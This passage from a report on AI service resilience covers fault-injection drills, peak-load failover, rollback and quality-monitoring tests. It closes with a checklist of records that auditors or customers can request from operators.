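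These rules should make it cheaper for firms that already want a second cloud to prepare one. They do not require anyone to keep a backup, and being able to move data over several weeks does not help in a one-day outage. The Commission is still investigating how well the law suits cloud services, so it is too early to judge its effect on resilience.

### Testing whether the defences work

A drill can show whether a backup works before users need it. The general method is called fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault to see how the system responds. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, reviewed 160 papers and code repositories and found gaps between the faults that tools could inject and those that happen in practice. At the service level, the tools covered bad data, faulty API calls, network problems and attacks.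 The survey also lists deployment faults, such as outdated models, wrong file paths and badly allocated chips, as real causes of failure, but doesn't include them in the faults that tools inject at that level. An operator should therefore also choose drills from its own incident log. The log should contain many examples, since Yu and colleagues count 173 outages of ChatGPT in 2023.

The most important drill moves all the traffic from one platform to another at a busy time. Suppose two platforms each run at 30% of capacity at night and 60% at the daily peak. A failover test at night would raise the remaining platform's load to 60%, which it can easily handle, but at the peak it would need 120% of its capacity. Engineers can approach the full load in steps, such as 10%, 25% and 50% of the traffic, and stop if errors exceed a preset limit. They should hold the full load for at least an hour,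 since queues and memory use can build up slowly.

A firm can simulate an outage by blocking its own connections to a cloud region, such as Amazon's in Virginia, or to a whole vendor. The block should include the login system, monitoring tools and stored files, because engineers often discover only during such a test that the tool for switching vendors runs on the blocked vendor. The test cannot reproduce the effect of thousands of other customers switching at the same time, so the firm should treat any backup capacity that is not in its contract as uncertain.

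Testing one fault at a time would probably have missed the combination of conditions behind the Microsoft outage. Such combinations are more common than they sound. If maintenance reduces capacity 10% of the time, traffic is at its peak 15% of the time, and another service's traffic arrives 1% of the time, all three coincide for about 1.3 hours a year, provided they are independent. But an operator cannot test every combination. Twelve conditions make 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, which would take more than five years to test at one a week. It makes sense to start with combinations that both reduce capacity and raise demand, and to run the tests in a cell without real users.

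Rollback drills show whether the 30 minutes in the worked example is realistic. Engineers should separately time how long they take to notice a fault, decide what to do and restore the old version. They should practise with each kind of change, because model weights can take far longer to restore than standing instructions, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. One drill should take place while the control plane is unavailable. Another should check whether any automatic process reinstalls the bad version, as one did at OpenAI on 25 July 2026.

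Operators can test their quality monitoring in a similar way. They can copy some requests, replace 0.8% of the answers to the copies with answers from a much weaker model, and measure how long the monitoring takes to raise an alarm. Users never see the replaced answers, and the engineers on duty should not know about the test. If nobody notices within a week, the canary gives little protection against that kind of fault.

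A few successful drills prove little, as do a few years without an incident. Even 30 successes in a row, which would take two and a half years of monthly drills, would rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Drills are mainly useful for finding faults to fix.

A service and its suppliers can also change a lot between drills. In October 2025, Anthropic described an approach based on three families of chip. A year later its prospectus listed four, having added AMD. Between May and October 2026 it made deals for up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX, and around the end of September it began signing leases for data centres of its own. A firm that relies on Claude would have had to revise its map of shared dependencies several times. It makes sense to repeat the relevant measurements after each new model, chip, site or vendor, and to repeat all of them at least once a year in case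 the firm has missed a change.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer may be an auditor, a regulator, an insurer or a customer. Written policies show what an operator intends to do, so it is better to ask for records of what happened:

- A dated map of what each service and its backup share, with a source for every entry and unknown layers marked as possibly shared.
- The past year's incidents, with the share of the service affected, the duration and the trigger for each, and a note of whether different hardware would have helped.
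- The measured joint failure rate of each service and its backup, with the number of joint incidents and the uncertainty.
- Equivalence results for every platform that serves users, including how much the outputs vary when nothing is wrong.
- Spare capacity at the busiest hour of the past month, what those chips were doing at the time, and how long they would take to start serving users.
- A list of every update channel, including vendors' automatic updates, with the largest share of the service that each can reach at once.
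- The error rate and the time taken in the latest failover at peak load.
- The log of a drill that cut off a whole region or vendor, including anything that stopped working unexpectedly.
- The results of at least one test with several faults at the same time.
- Timed rollbacks for code, configuration, drivers and model weights.
- The smallest loss of quality that monitoring has detected in a test, and how long it took.
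- Contracts that state the backup vendor's request limits, the capacity it has reserved, and how much notice it gives before it moves work to a new site.
- Unfinished repairs from earlier incidents and drills, each with an owner and a date. Microsoft's repairs after its November outage run into 2027, and 365Fanatic notes that some have no date yet.
- The failures that none of the defences would stop, such as an error in the shared model, and a tested plan for doing the work without AI.
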